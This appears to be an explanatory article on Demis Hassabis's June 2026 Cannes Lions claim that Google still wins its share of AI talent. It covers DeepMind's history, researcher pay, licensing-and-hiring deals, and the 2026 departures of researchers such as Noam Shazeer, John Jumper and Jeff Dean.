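# Demis Hassabis's June 2026 claim that Google still wins AI talent

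## What is Google DeepMind, and why do rivals compete for its researchers?

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence (AI) lab of Google, which is owned by Alphabet. It builds Gemini, Google's main family of AI models and the chatbot of the same name, and does scientific research, most famously on the shapes of proteins. Google created the lab in April 2023 by merging DeepMind in London with Google Brain in California. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, ran the merged lab as chief executive until August 2026. In June 2026, two of the lab's best-known researchers left for rival companies, and Hassabis responded publicly that Google still wins its share of the best people.

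### Two laboratories and a merger

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across a broad range of tasks. Hassabis later recalled in a note to staff that many people then thought of this as science fiction (Google DeepMind, 2023). Google bought the company in 2014, at a price that press accounts put between $400 million and $650 million, although Meta had offered more. In an interview for Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), Hassabis said he knew the founders were in some ways underselling, but Google had the computing power the research needed.

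DeepMind became known for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to raise a score. One early program learned 49 Atari games using only the pixels on the screen. AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. AlphaFold, which followed in 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids, and it earned Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The lab hired professors and new doctoral graduates and largely left them to do research. In *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* (Smith, 2023), a former employee says the company had in effect "bought academia".

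Google Brain began in 2011 inside X, Google's division for speculative projects, and stayed closer to the company's business. According to Google DeepMind's own history, Brain's work included systems that rank search results and place advertisements, as well as TensorFlow, a widely used software library for building neural networks. In 2017 Brain researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind almost every large language model today, including those Google's competitors sell.

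According to Data Center Dynamics, DeepMind and Brain competed for attention and resources, with DeepMind leaning towards long-term research and Brain towards commercial use. DeepMind's founders also wanted more independence from Google, which in 2021 turned down their proposal to give the lab the legal structure of a nonprofit.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and less than five months later Google merged DeepMind and Brain. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as the latest of the company's moves to avoid falling behind. Google said one focused team would make faster progress, and named Hassabis chief executive and Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Brain, chief scientist. In the 2026 interview, Hassabis said more bluntly that the labs merged because even Google did not have enough computing power for two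 separate frontier projects. He also claimed, without explaining the figure, that about 90% of the modern AI industry rests on discoveries by one of the two groups, and said that Google had the "deepest and broadest research bench". He used nearly the same words on stage four months later.

Sid Jayakumar, a former DeepMind researcher, told Smith that some researchers on the more basic projects had low morale because the lab no longer prioritized the work it had hired them to do. Jayakumar himself thought the turn to products was right. Smith counted sixteen former DeepMind employees who had started companies in the twelve months to November 2023, up from seven in the year before, so people were leaving well before 2026.

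Hassabis calls the merged lab the "engine room" of Google. Its models run in Search, YouTube, Chrome and the Gemini app, which had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. The lab also makes the video generator Veo, the image generator Nano Banana, and Genie 3, which generates environments that a user can move around in. Other teams work on robots, weather forecasting and the effects of variations in DNA. A lab that sold only a chatbot would have no obvious need for many of these people, so the range of work helps in judging what Hassabis meant by a broad bench.

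### Why a few people command so much attention

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of them, including Google DeepMind. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and has around a billion users. Anthropic makes the Claude models, which are especially popular with programmers. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, rebuilt its AI effort in 2025 as Meta Superintelligence Labs. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is Elon Musk's lab. Its parent company now rents some computing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

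All five spend heavily on chips and electricity. The most expensive single training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $10 billion, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports.

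Most of the money spent on research computing goes to work other than the training run that produces the finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about 10% paid for the final training of models it released. The rest went to smaller trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. They found shares of 12% and 23% for final training at two much smaller Chinese companies. Most of the budget therefore depends on researchers' judgement about which ideas to test and which results will still hold when the model is a thousand times larger. Few people have made those decisions at full scale, because few companies have trained such a large model.

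In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much computing power individual innovations save. They trained small language models with and without particular innovations and compared the computing power that each needed to reach the same quality. Most individual changes saved less than half. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing power than the LSTM, the older design it replaced, to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They put the saving at about 77 times at the scale of the large models of 2017. They extrapolated that last number from models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is tiny by current standards, so the exact multiple deserves little weight. It is harder to dismiss their finding that a few changes produced most of the gains. By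 the same method, two changes account for 88% of the gains to 2023 that they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. These were the transformer and a better rule, published by a DeepMind team in 2022, for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training text.

Both ideas came from the labs that became Google DeepMind, which partly explains why recruiters look there. But Google published them, so its competitors could use them for free. A company that hires one of these researchers is paying for the next idea and for unwritten knowledge of what failed, though neither is guaranteed.

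Mistakes are expensive too. In 2025 Meta delayed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, in a year when it planned some $72 billion of capital spending. Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, trace the failure to particular technical choices:

- To save memory, Meta had the model process long texts in fixed blocks. The first words of each block had no direct access to what came before, which hurt any chain of reasoning longer than a block.
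- Partway through training, Meta changed the method by which the model assigns words to its specialised sub-networks, and performance dropped.
- It also switched in mid-run to text from its own web crawler, which the team then struggled to clean.

According to an outside reconstruction that Meta has not confirmed, these problems arose because the company had competing research directions and nobody to decide between them. Meta had plenty of money and chips at the time. The reconstruction fits with press reports. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal account that senior executives blamed the team that built the Llama 4 models.

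In a May 2025 Reuters report carried by Gulf Times, eight people familiar with the market gave estimates of how many people can make such decisions well, ranging from a few dozen to around a thousand. The report also cites a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about researchers 10,000 times as effective as ordinary ones. Nobody has measured such a difference, and recruiters have reasons to describe the people they seek as rare, but the high pay on offer is real.

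### How labs pay researchers

A senior researcher at a technology company receives a salary, often a bonus, and shares in the company. The shares usually make up much of the total. Even top engineers outside the small group of leading researchers average $281,000 a year in salary and $261,000 in shares, according to the Reuters report. Leading researchers receive more than $10 million a year at OpenAI and have been offered $20 million a year by Google DeepMind. Meta's offers were higher still in the summer of 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that it typically offered the people it most wanted $200 million over four years.

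The promised shares vest, meaning they become the employee's own in stages, normally over four years. Someone who leaves halfway through an even four-year schedule keeps half the grant and loses the rest, which a rival may have to replace to hire them. Google DeepMind cut the period to three years on some grants. This makes each year's portion a third larger, but it also lets the employee leave a year sooner with the full grant.

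The value of the shares depends on who issues them. Pre-IPO equity is stock, or options to buy stock, in a company that has not yet made its initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public. It can be hard to sell and may end up worthless, but it can also multiply in value. Victor described a recruiting pitch based on this possibility from late 2023 in *OpenAI's New Weapon in Talent War With Google*. OpenAI was valued at $27 billion and was preparing a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion, and its recruiters told Google researchers to join before the price changed. A grant of $5 million at the old valuation would be worth about $15 million at the new one.

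Google cannot make that offer. Alphabet has been publicly traded since 2004 and was already worth $3.9 trillion in February 2026, so it would have to reach nearly $12 trillion to triple in value. But its shares are much easier to sell, and they rose by about 65% in 2025.

Researchers do not always take the highest-paying offer. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, told Reuters that OpenAI did not make him the best financial offer he had in 2023. He joined because the company would commit people and computing power to the work he wanted to do.

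### Hiring a team without buying the company

A large company that wants a whole team can use a licensing-and-hiring deal, which lawyers also call a reverse acquihire. The company pays to license a start-up's technology and hires the founders and much of the staff, but does not buy the start-up. What remains of the start-up continues under its old name. Mintz (2026), a law firm, notes that such deals often avoid US regulators' formal merger review.

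Microsoft's deal with the start-up Inflection AI in March 2024 is the usual example. Inflection had raised about $1.3 billion less than a year earlier, and NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, stresses that few people thought it needed rescuing. Microsoft paid $620 million for a licence to Inflection's models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring, according to the American Action Forum, a policy institute. The founders and 70 employees moved to Microsoft. The two payments come to roughly $9 million for each person who moved, although some of the price was presumably for the models. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors.

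Amazon reached a similar arrangement with Adept in June 2024, and Google has used the method at least twice, with Character.AI in 2024 and with the coding start-up Windsurf in 2025. According to DT Next, founders accept these deals because they can continue their research with a large company's resources without having to make a business profitable. Regulators have begun to object, and the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission signalled in January 2026 that the agency was looking at the deals more closely. The deals also make it harder to count who wins talent, because a researcher who arrives this way is effectively part of a purchase.

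### Google's position before June 2026

When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, the model took the lead on most public tests. The investor Tunguz wrote that it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 19 of 20 benchmarks and was the first to pass a rating of 1,500 on LMArena, a site where users vote between competing models' answers. Google added it to Search on the day of release, a first for a Gemini model. OpenAI declared an internal "code red". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, credits Gemini 3 and Nano Banana with the rise in Alphabet's shares that year, though Gemini 3 can explain only part of the rise because it came out only six weeks before the year ended. Some later accounts are less favorable. Cyprus Mail wrote in August 2026 that people widely saw the model as having narrowed Google's gap with its leading competitors.

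The lead lasted into the new year. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reported that an update, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked first on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

By spring Anthropic and OpenAI had moved ahead, most clearly in coding, where models had started to complete whole programming tasks on their own. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first three months of 2026, according to You and Bye (2026) in *An update on AI's most important number*. The commentator Parekh, in *AI*, cites the popularity of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, as the main reason. Chips do not obviously explain the change, since Epoch AI's central estimate is that Anthropic had about a quarter less computing power than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, with wide margins of error for both companies.

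The harshest assessment of Google came from Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*. Writing in July, they said that only OpenAI and Anthropic were in the race at the frontier, that Google had declined badly since Gemini 3, and that its coding products were far from competitive. They also thought it quite possible that Meta, a year after the Behemoth failure, would pass Google within six months. Their newsletter is opinionated, and one of its writers lives with an Anthropic researcher, but the revenue figures are consistent with their view on coding.

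## What did Hassabis say at Cannes Lions?

Hassabis made the claim on Tuesday, June 23, 2026, at Cannes Lions, an annual advertising festival in the south of France. He spoke for about half an hour with Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, in front of an audience at the Google Beach, the company's festival venue. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, and John Jumper had just announced that they were leaving Google, Shazeer for OpenAI and Jumper for Anthropic. Alphabet's shares had fallen 5% the day before.

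Hassabis spoke at the festival twice. Marketing Edge's *Cannes Lions 2026* (2026) dates the conversation with Albergotti to Tuesday and a second one, with Francine Lacqua of Bloomberg, to Wednesday. The festival's programme, Cannes Lions' *The Future of Creativity with Demis Hassabis* (2026), lists the second for 2:30 p.m. Semafor updated its article at 10:43 that morning, Cannes time, so the quotes cannot have come from the Wednesday session.

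### A minute and a half on talent

Albergotti first asked whether text-based models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can write software and may soon improve themselves, could lead to AGI, or whether AGI needs models that also learn from pictures and video. Hassabis answered that a full AGI system would have to understand the physical world. He also mentioned the depth of Google's research team and its share of past breakthroughs. Albergotti said he would take the answer as a no.

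Albergotti next asked whether DeepMind still had the right talent to win the race to AGI, according to CEOInterviews.AI's transcript, *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google’s Still Winning AI Talent* (2026). Albergotti said that Google and DeepMind had once seemed to have almost all the major AI talent, but now faced at least three major competitors.

Hassabis replied that people move a lot between all the leading labs, but that "we win our fair share of the top talent". He said Google has "by far the biggest and broadest research bench" of any leading lab and continues to produce frontier work, both in its main models and in video models such as Omni and Veo. He expects the video models to feed into the main ones eventually. He called the market "ferociously competitive", probably more so than any the technology industry has seen. He thought this was inevitable, and spent the rest of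 his answer recalling that in 2010 almost nobody in industry worked on AI and academics considered it career suicide. Albergotti then asked about tools for advertisers, and none of the other nine questions the site lists was about talent.

Hassabis opened with "Yeah", which may have been a yes or just a way of starting to talk. The rest of his answer didn't directly address whether Google has the people to win, since a lab can hire its fair share, have the largest staff and still come second. Given how Albergotti had put the question, the reply also conceded that a company that once had nearly everyone now gets a share. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, recalled on the same day that DeepMind used to brag that no one ever left.

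### How Semafor reported it

Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google’s still winning AI talent*, quoted the same words in a different order. On stage, Hassabis mentioned the fair share first, and his next word was "but". That makes the fair share sound like a concession before his main point, roughly that his company gets its part of the hiring, but its bench sets it apart. The article puts the bench first and the fair share after it in a separate sentence, so the fair share reads as a second boast.

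The headline goes further than Hassabis did. It uses his verb, but many readers will take "still winning AI talent" to mean that Google comes out ahead, whereas four labs could each win a fair share by taking a quarter of the hires. Albergotti also wrote that Hassabis remained confident in Google's ability to attract and retain the best people, but Hassabis didn't mention retention in his answer about talent. The difference matters because a lab can hire well and still lose the people it most wants to keep. Business Insider's *The AI talent wars are heating up again* (2026) attributes nearly the same phrase about attracting and retaining people to a Google spokesperson, so Albergotti's wording may have come from the press office.

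The transcript has errors, such as spelling Cannes as "CAN". But a Chinese translation of the interview, 凤凰网's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！* (2026), which the news site Phoenix ran on June 26, has the same question and the same order of answer, including the "but". The translator does not seem to have worked from the same text, since Hassabis names the image tool Nano Banana in the Chinese and Imagen in the English. In both versions, he compares Google with the "leading" labs, a word missing from Semafor's quotation. That word narrows the claim a little, to the handful of companies at the frontier.

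The Chinese version translates "fair share" in two ways. The introduction puts it roughly as winning the part that Google ought to win, and the full text as attracting a considerable part of the top talent. English speakers also use the phrase in both senses.

Hassabis told Fortune in February that Google had the "deepest and broadest" bench, and said the same to the podcaster Harry Stebbings in an interview transcribed by Versolexis, so he didn't come up with the bench line to answer the departures. At Cannes, he again called the bench the broadest and deepest a few minutes before the talent question. He changed "deepest" to "biggest" only when he answered that question. That may be chance, but a sports team needs a deep bench when it loses a star, and a claim about size is much easier to defend than one about depth.

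Hassabis's reply is probably weak evidence of how well his lab is competing for people, because he would have said something reassuring whether or not he was worried. His parent company had lost 5% of its market value the day before. Admitting that the lab was losing could also have made things worse, since, as Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) pointed out, one major departure can spur others. His choice of "fair share" is slightly more informative, because he could have made a larger boast about hiring but made it about the bench instead.

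### What would make the claim true

In his answer, Hassabis made three claims that outsiders can test: Google gets its fair share of hires, it has the largest research bench, and it has the broadest one. Any of them could be true without the others.

In hiring, a "fair" share could mean an equal one, which is about a quarter if Google has three serious rivals. It could also mean a share in proportion to size, which is a harder standard for a big lab. Suppose four labs employ 10,000 researchers, 4,000 of them at Google, and together hire 2,000 more in a year. If Google hires 500, it gets an equal share. But it would need to hire 800 to keep pace with its size. With only 500 hires, its share of all the researchers would drop from 40% to 37.5% if nobody left. On the proportional reading, the two halves of Hassabis's sentence are in tension, because the bigger his bench is, the more people he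 has to hire to get a fair share.

The best evidence would be what people decide when they have offers from both Google and a rival. Labs know this about their own offers but have little reason to publish it. The next best evidence is the flow of people between labs, adjusted for size. If one lab is four times as large as another and employees at both are equally likely to switch, four times as many people will leave the large lab for the small one as will move the other way. A list of people who left Google for Anthropic therefore proves little by itself. Stronger evidence against Hassabis would be that Google's researchers were clearly more likely to leave for a rival than the rival's were to come to Google, or that Google's share of new hires was falling steadily. Tom Hurd, whose firm Zeki Data tracks such hiring, told Fortune (2026) in August that competitors were taking some of DeepMind's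 share in Europe.

Anyone running such a test also has to decide who counts as "top talent" before comparing hires and departures. Otherwise Google's defenders can decide afterward that the people who left weren't top talent, and its critics can do the same with the people who joined.

The claim about size seems simpler to check, though the result depends on whom you count. A narrow count would cover research scientists at Google DeepMind, while a wider one would add the engineers who train the models and researchers elsewhere in Google. It is unclear which group Hassabis meant, because Albergotti asked about DeepMind, his headline refers to Google, and Hassabis said "we". Company accounts, staff profiles and the author lists of papers could help estimate the numbers. "By far" implies a wide gap, so a rival with a research staff of about the same size would refute this part of the claim.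 The two famous departures would not refute it, because they hardly change the headcount.

Breadth means how many fields a lab works in at a serious level. A large company can put a small team on anything, so the evidence should be results that specialists in each field use or build on. A rival that chooses to concentrate on coding will have less breadth, but may not mind. It would count against Hassabis if a rival produced such results in as many fields as Google, or if Google were cutting back its work in some fields. There was already some sign of such cutting back. Kahn wrote that Google DeepMind still had a large team working on scientific problems, but that there was a sense that science had become less of a priority than in the years just before ChatGPT.

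Hassabis's remark about putting out "absolute frontier work" was a claim about models, and it was the part of his answer most open to challenge that week. Kahn reported that Google's top models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often ranked outside the top five on public leaderboards, behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI and some Chinese labs. The examples Hassabis gave, Omni and Veo, were video models.

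### The case for not worrying

Google's spokesperson told Semafor that the small number of departures would not affect the company's overall trajectory. Business Insider carried a fuller version of the statement, which added that the talent pool includes top-level PhDs, researchers and engineers, and that Google also attracts people from rival labs. The numbers are hard to dispute, but the argument treats researchers as more or less interchangeable, and Google had not behaved as if they were. In 2024 it paid $2.7 billion to license the technology of Noam Shazeer's start-up, Character.AI, and to hire him back. Samira Khan, a Google DeepMind employee, wrote on X that the density of talent at Google gives it a built-in resilience, but she also acknowledged that "there is just one Noam Shazeer".

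Albergotti traced Hassabis's confidence to Google's data, hardware and computing power, although Hassabis mentioned none of these when asked about talent. Google designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and Albergotti described access to them as one of the most compelling recruiting tools in the industry. Noam Brown's reasons for choosing OpenAI suggest that Albergotti is partly right. But researchers care about how much of the computing power they can use, and Khan's post also described "incredible internal competition for resources" at Google. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic was not far behind Google DeepMind in total computing power. If Google's bench really is by far the biggest, it has to divide its chips among more people, and a researcher at Anthropic may well have more computing power to use.

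Google is also betting on several lines of research at once. Albergotti argued that people who rank Anthropic first and OpenAI close behind are assuming that text-based language models lead to AGI. Google thinks the race is far from over and the lead will keep changing hands, so it also works on video, music and biotechnology. The next day, in *The link between AI for art and AI for science*, Albergotti (2026) described Hassabis's proposed "Einstein test", which is whether a model that had only the evidence available to Einstein could rediscover relativity. Albergotti thought that today's models probably could not. They may lack an understanding of the physical world, which they might get from images and sound in a way they cannot from text. The abilities that help someone generate an advertisement could then also help to train a robot or analyze pictures of cells. If that is right, Google's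 video researchers are working on AGI too, and anyone who counts only language-model specialists is underestimating Google's AI talent.

Other people in the industry were betting differently. According to Axios, many of them thought models would soon start improving on their own. If so, the most important researchers are those building models that can program and do research, and Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead in coding at the time. Breadth would then be a disadvantage, at least for a few years. Hassabis did not dismiss this possibility, and told Albergotti that Google was also pushing hard on coding.

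In a separate section giving his own opinion, Albergotti wrote that departures like these often cause more trouble for public relations than for operations. He thought the most important contest is at universities, where companies court the best PhD candidates, and that the next breakthroughs are more likely to come from ten brilliant people fresh out of college than from one executive who made big discoveries years ago. He gave no figures for this. Earlier in the article, he wrote that a single new algorithm can unlock billions in revenue, and that individual researchers have gained enormous leverage as a result. The two views are a little hard to reconcile, because they are consistent only if the next such algorithm comes from someone who is not yet famous.

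That could well happen, but it understates what famous researchers contribute. Axios argued that the researchers labs most want can tell which ideas are worth trying, have already run very large experiments, and draw other good people to the lab. New PhDs will rarely have that experience. And if well-known scientists attract other scientists, Google's contest for students is tied to its contest for stars, since a student choosing between labs is likely to ask who they would work with.

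## Who left Google DeepMind in 2026, and where did they go?

Google lost at least nine prominent AI researchers between January and August 2026. When Hassabis spoke in Cannes on June 23, three of them had left or said they were leaving. Bloomberg reported two more departures the next day, and another four researchers announced in August that they were leaving. Four of the nine went to OpenAI or Anthropic. The other five founded two start-ups, and Google invested in both.

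| Name | Role at Google | Known for | Destination | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Silver | Head of reinforcement learning | AlphaGo, AlphaZero | Ineffable Intelligence (founder) | January |
| Noam Shazeer | Vice president, Gemini co-lead | Transformer, LaMDA | OpenAI | June 17 |
| John Jumper | Vice president | AlphaFold | Anthropic | June 19 |
| Jonas Adler | Researcher, AI coding | AlphaFold, Gemini | Anthropic | June 24 (press report) |
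| Alexander Pritzel | Researcher, pretraining | AlphaFold, Gemini | Anthropic | June 24 (press report) |
| Jeff Dean | Chief scientist, Gemini co-lead | Google's computing systems, Google Brain | Discovery Loop (co-founder) | August 5 |
| Sanjay Ghemawat | Senior fellow | Google's computing systems | Discovery Loop (co-founder) | August 5 |
| Oriol Vinyals | Vice president, Gemini co-lead | AlphaStar, Gemini | Discovery Loop (co-founder) | August 5 |
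| Quoc Le | Researcher | Co-founding Google Brain | Discovery Loop (co-founder) | August 5 |

### David Silver and Ineffable Intelligence

Silver was one of DeepMind's first employees and knew Hassabis from university. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he had been on sabbatical for some months when the lab told staff in January that he was leaving. British company records show that his company, Ineffable Intelligence, was formed in November 2025 and that he became a director on January 16.

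Silver's field is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, which was behind many of DeepMind's early successes. AlphaGo first trained on human games. The later AlphaZero started with only the rules and played against itself until it was better than any human at Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. MuZero reached a similar level without being given the rules. Silver also worked on AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, and AlphaProof, which solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

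Silver thinks language models have a limit that these programs did not. A language model first learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote. People then rate its answers, and it is trained to give more of the kinds they liked. Both stages depend on what humans already know. Kahn illustrates the problem with a move AlphaGo made in 2016 against the champion Lee Sedol. Expert commentators thought it was a mistake, but it proved to be a key to winning the game. If human raters had been training the program, they might well have marked the move down, and the program would have learned not to play it.

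Go suits this argument unusually well. The rules are exact and every game has a winner, so a program can play millions of games and always find out how it did. Similarly, a computer can check a formal proof. The source of a score is much less clear in medicine or history, where nobody can replay events millions of times to see what happens. Labs also use reinforcement learning to train language models in mathematics and programming, where software can check many of the answers. Silver's expertise was therefore useful to Gemini too, even if he doubted that language models were enough. He is a co-author of the first Gemini paper.

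Ineffable says it wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. It raised $1.1 billion in its first round, at a valuation of $5.1 billion including the new money. Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from the company's lawyers, calls this the largest seed round in European history. Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round, and Quartz (2026) lists Nvidia, Google and a British government fund among the other investors. The law firm Ashurst, which advised Google on the deal, confirms that Google took part. The whole round bought about 22% of the company, so Google can have bought only a small minority stake.

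Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked directly with Silver on AlphaGo, had already left in 2024 to found Reflection AI with Misha Laskin, another DeepMind researcher, according to Fortune.

### Noam Shazeer and the $2.7 billion return

Shazeer joined Google in 2000, and his early work included the search engine's spell checker. In 2017 he co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer. Earlier language networks mostly processed text one word at a time and compressed the earlier words into a running summary. In a transformer, a calculation called attention links each word directly to other words in the text, which makes it easier to connect words that are far apart. During training, chips can also do this calculation for all the words at once, so companies could train much larger models on much more text.

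Shazeer then helped build LaMDA, one of Google's first chatbots based on a large language model. Google would not release it, and he left in frustration in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Kahn writes that, before leaving, Shazeer is thought to have written an anonymous memo, later leaked, claiming that Google had become too bureaucratic and afraid of risk to beat smaller rivals in AI.

Shazeer founded Character.AI with Daniel De Freitas, who had led the LaMDA project. Its users talk to chatbots that play real or fictional people. The company raised $193 million and reached a valuation of $1 billion. In August 2024 Google hired both founders and part of their research team in a licensing deal that reportedly cost it $2.7 billion. Character.AI stopped developing its own models and used free ones instead, such as Meta's Llama 3.1.

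The terms suggest that Google paid roughly what the whole company was worth. According to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the last funding round. If every shareholder got that price, the total would be around $2.5 billion. Yet Google did not acquire the company, and its license was non-exclusive, so Character.AI could license the same technology to someone else. Quartz (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that the deal also required Shazeer to return to Google. Shibu (2024), in *Google Is Paying $2.7 Billion to Reportedly Rehire an Early Employee*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that his return was the main reason for the deal.

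Fortune (2026) reported in January that lawyers in cases over the death or psychological harm of children who had used Character.AI's chatbots argued that Google shared responsibility. They said Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying technology while working on LaMDA at Google.

Back at Google, Shazeer became a vice president of engineering and one of three technical leaders of Gemini. The other two were Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. His task was to improve Gemini's reasoning, its ability to work through a problem in steps before answering. Dey and Cai (2026), in *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*, note that people credit him as a key figure in closing Gemini's gap with ChatGPT, while The Decoder wrote that Google's reasoning models still had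 not caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

He announced his move to OpenAI on X on Wednesday, June 17, about 22 months after the Character.AI deal. Google's $2.7 billion also bought the license and brought in the other researchers, and De Freitas was still at Google DeepMind in January 2026. But if the Journal was right about the purpose of the deal, Google has lost the main thing it paid for.

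OpenAI hired someone who had helped run Gemini until that month. He is still bound to keep Google's trade secrets, but he knows which ideas didn't work.

### John Jumper and two AlphaFold colleagues

Two days later, on June 19, John Jumper announced that he was leaving the lab for Anthropic after nearly nine years. Hassabis had put him in charge of the AlphaFold team six months after Jumper finished his doctorate in theoretical chemistry.

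A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding a single shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold2, which won Jumper and Hassabis their half of the Nobel Prize, learned from shapes that laboratories had already found. It compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins. Two positions in the chain that tend to change together as proteins evolve are probably close to each other in the folded protein, and the network combines many such clues to place the atoms. More than two million scientists in 190 countries have used AlphaFold2, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (2026).

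Jumper may no longer have been working on biology when he left, though many headlines treated his exit as a loss for Google's biology research. Kahn, who had interviewed him several times, wrote that after the prize he kept working on models of how proteins bind to one another and to the small molecules used as drugs, and had also become interested in using large language models for science. Bloomberg, whose report Outlook Business relayed, described him as a key member of the team developing Google's AI for coding. Both accounts could be true if he moved from proteins to coding, but neither gives dates.

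Later news makes Bloomberg's version more plausible. On June 24 Bloomberg reported that Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with Jumper on AlphaFold, were also planning to leave for Anthropic. Adler was on the coding effort and Pritzel on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so neither was still working mainly on proteins. The Next Web's *Two more Gemini researchers are leaving Google for Anthropic* (2026) adds that people inside Google regarded both as key contributors to Gemini. Google had therefore already moved at least two AlphaFold scientists onto its main models, and it would not be surprising if it had moved Jumper too.

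The difference affects how much the departures hurt Google. In biology, Google still had a large team and a separate drug company, Isomorphic Labs. It was weakest in coding. Former employees told Bloomberg that Google had struggled to sell AI coding tools to businesses, and PYMNTS's *Google's Nobel-Winning AI Expert Departing for Anthropic* (2026) relays that staff and executives at the lab had recently raised the same concern. If Jumper and Adler both worked on the coding project, Google lost two of the people trying to fix its most obvious problem, and they went to the company whose coding tool was doing best.

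Anthropic did not say what Jumper would do there, but it may want him for biology. In April it had bought Coefficient Bio, a biotechnology start-up with fewer than ten employees, for $400 million in stock, or more than $40 million per employee. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also told Bloomberg that the company intended to do more in biology.

Neither Adler nor Pritzel had formally announced a move when Bloomberg's story came out, but by August, Fortune had listed both among the summer's exits. The story came only five days after Jumper's announcement, so all three may have been deciding at about the same time, rather than Adler and Pritzel following him.

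### Jeff Dean's group and Discovery Loop

The largest group left on August 5, when Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le announced that they were starting a company called Discovery Loop. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive the same day but stayed on as the lab's chair. A Google spokesperson said his change of role was not connected to the departures.

Dean had been at Google for 27 years, and Ghemawat had worked with him for most of that time. Together they built much of the software that lets Google treat thousands of ordinary computers as one machine. Their best-known system, MapReduce, splits a large job into pieces, sends the pieces to different computers and reruns any that fail. Training a frontier model is difficult in a similar way, because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks and some will break. Le co-founded Google Brain with Dean. Vinyals led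 the AlphaStar project before he became one of Gemini's leaders.

Discovery Loop wants to automate experiments. To test whether a new way of adjusting a network's parameters makes training faster, for example, someone has to write the code, train some small models, compare them with the old method and decide what to try next. The founders want software to do all of this thousands of times over, so that a handful of people could do the work of a very large team. In the announcement he published with Jacobs, Dean says the company will start with machine-learning research and be its own first customer. Later it hopes to help with other kinds of science and engineering. Dean told Wired that the idea had come together only in recent weeks, according to GeekWire.

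The company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business with a stated public purpose. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Dean told The New York Times the founders might make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest.

This loss is milder for Google than Shazeer's move to OpenAI. Google is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power for at least the first year. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in his note to staff that Google would also work with the company on a research framework for machine-learning systems. If the founders succeed, Google's stake will gain value and it may get to use some of the results. Shazeer's successes at OpenAI, by contrast, will go into products that compete directly with Gemini.

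The significance of Alphabet's investment is easy to overstate. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures are leading the funding round, and Alphabet is one of several smaller participants. Dean said the company would hire its founding team within weeks, and some of the most obvious candidates are people who worked for him at Google. Discovery Loop could also become a competitor, because every frontier lab wants automated machine-learning research. Owning a stake would not prevent that. Google has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which still hired Jumper.

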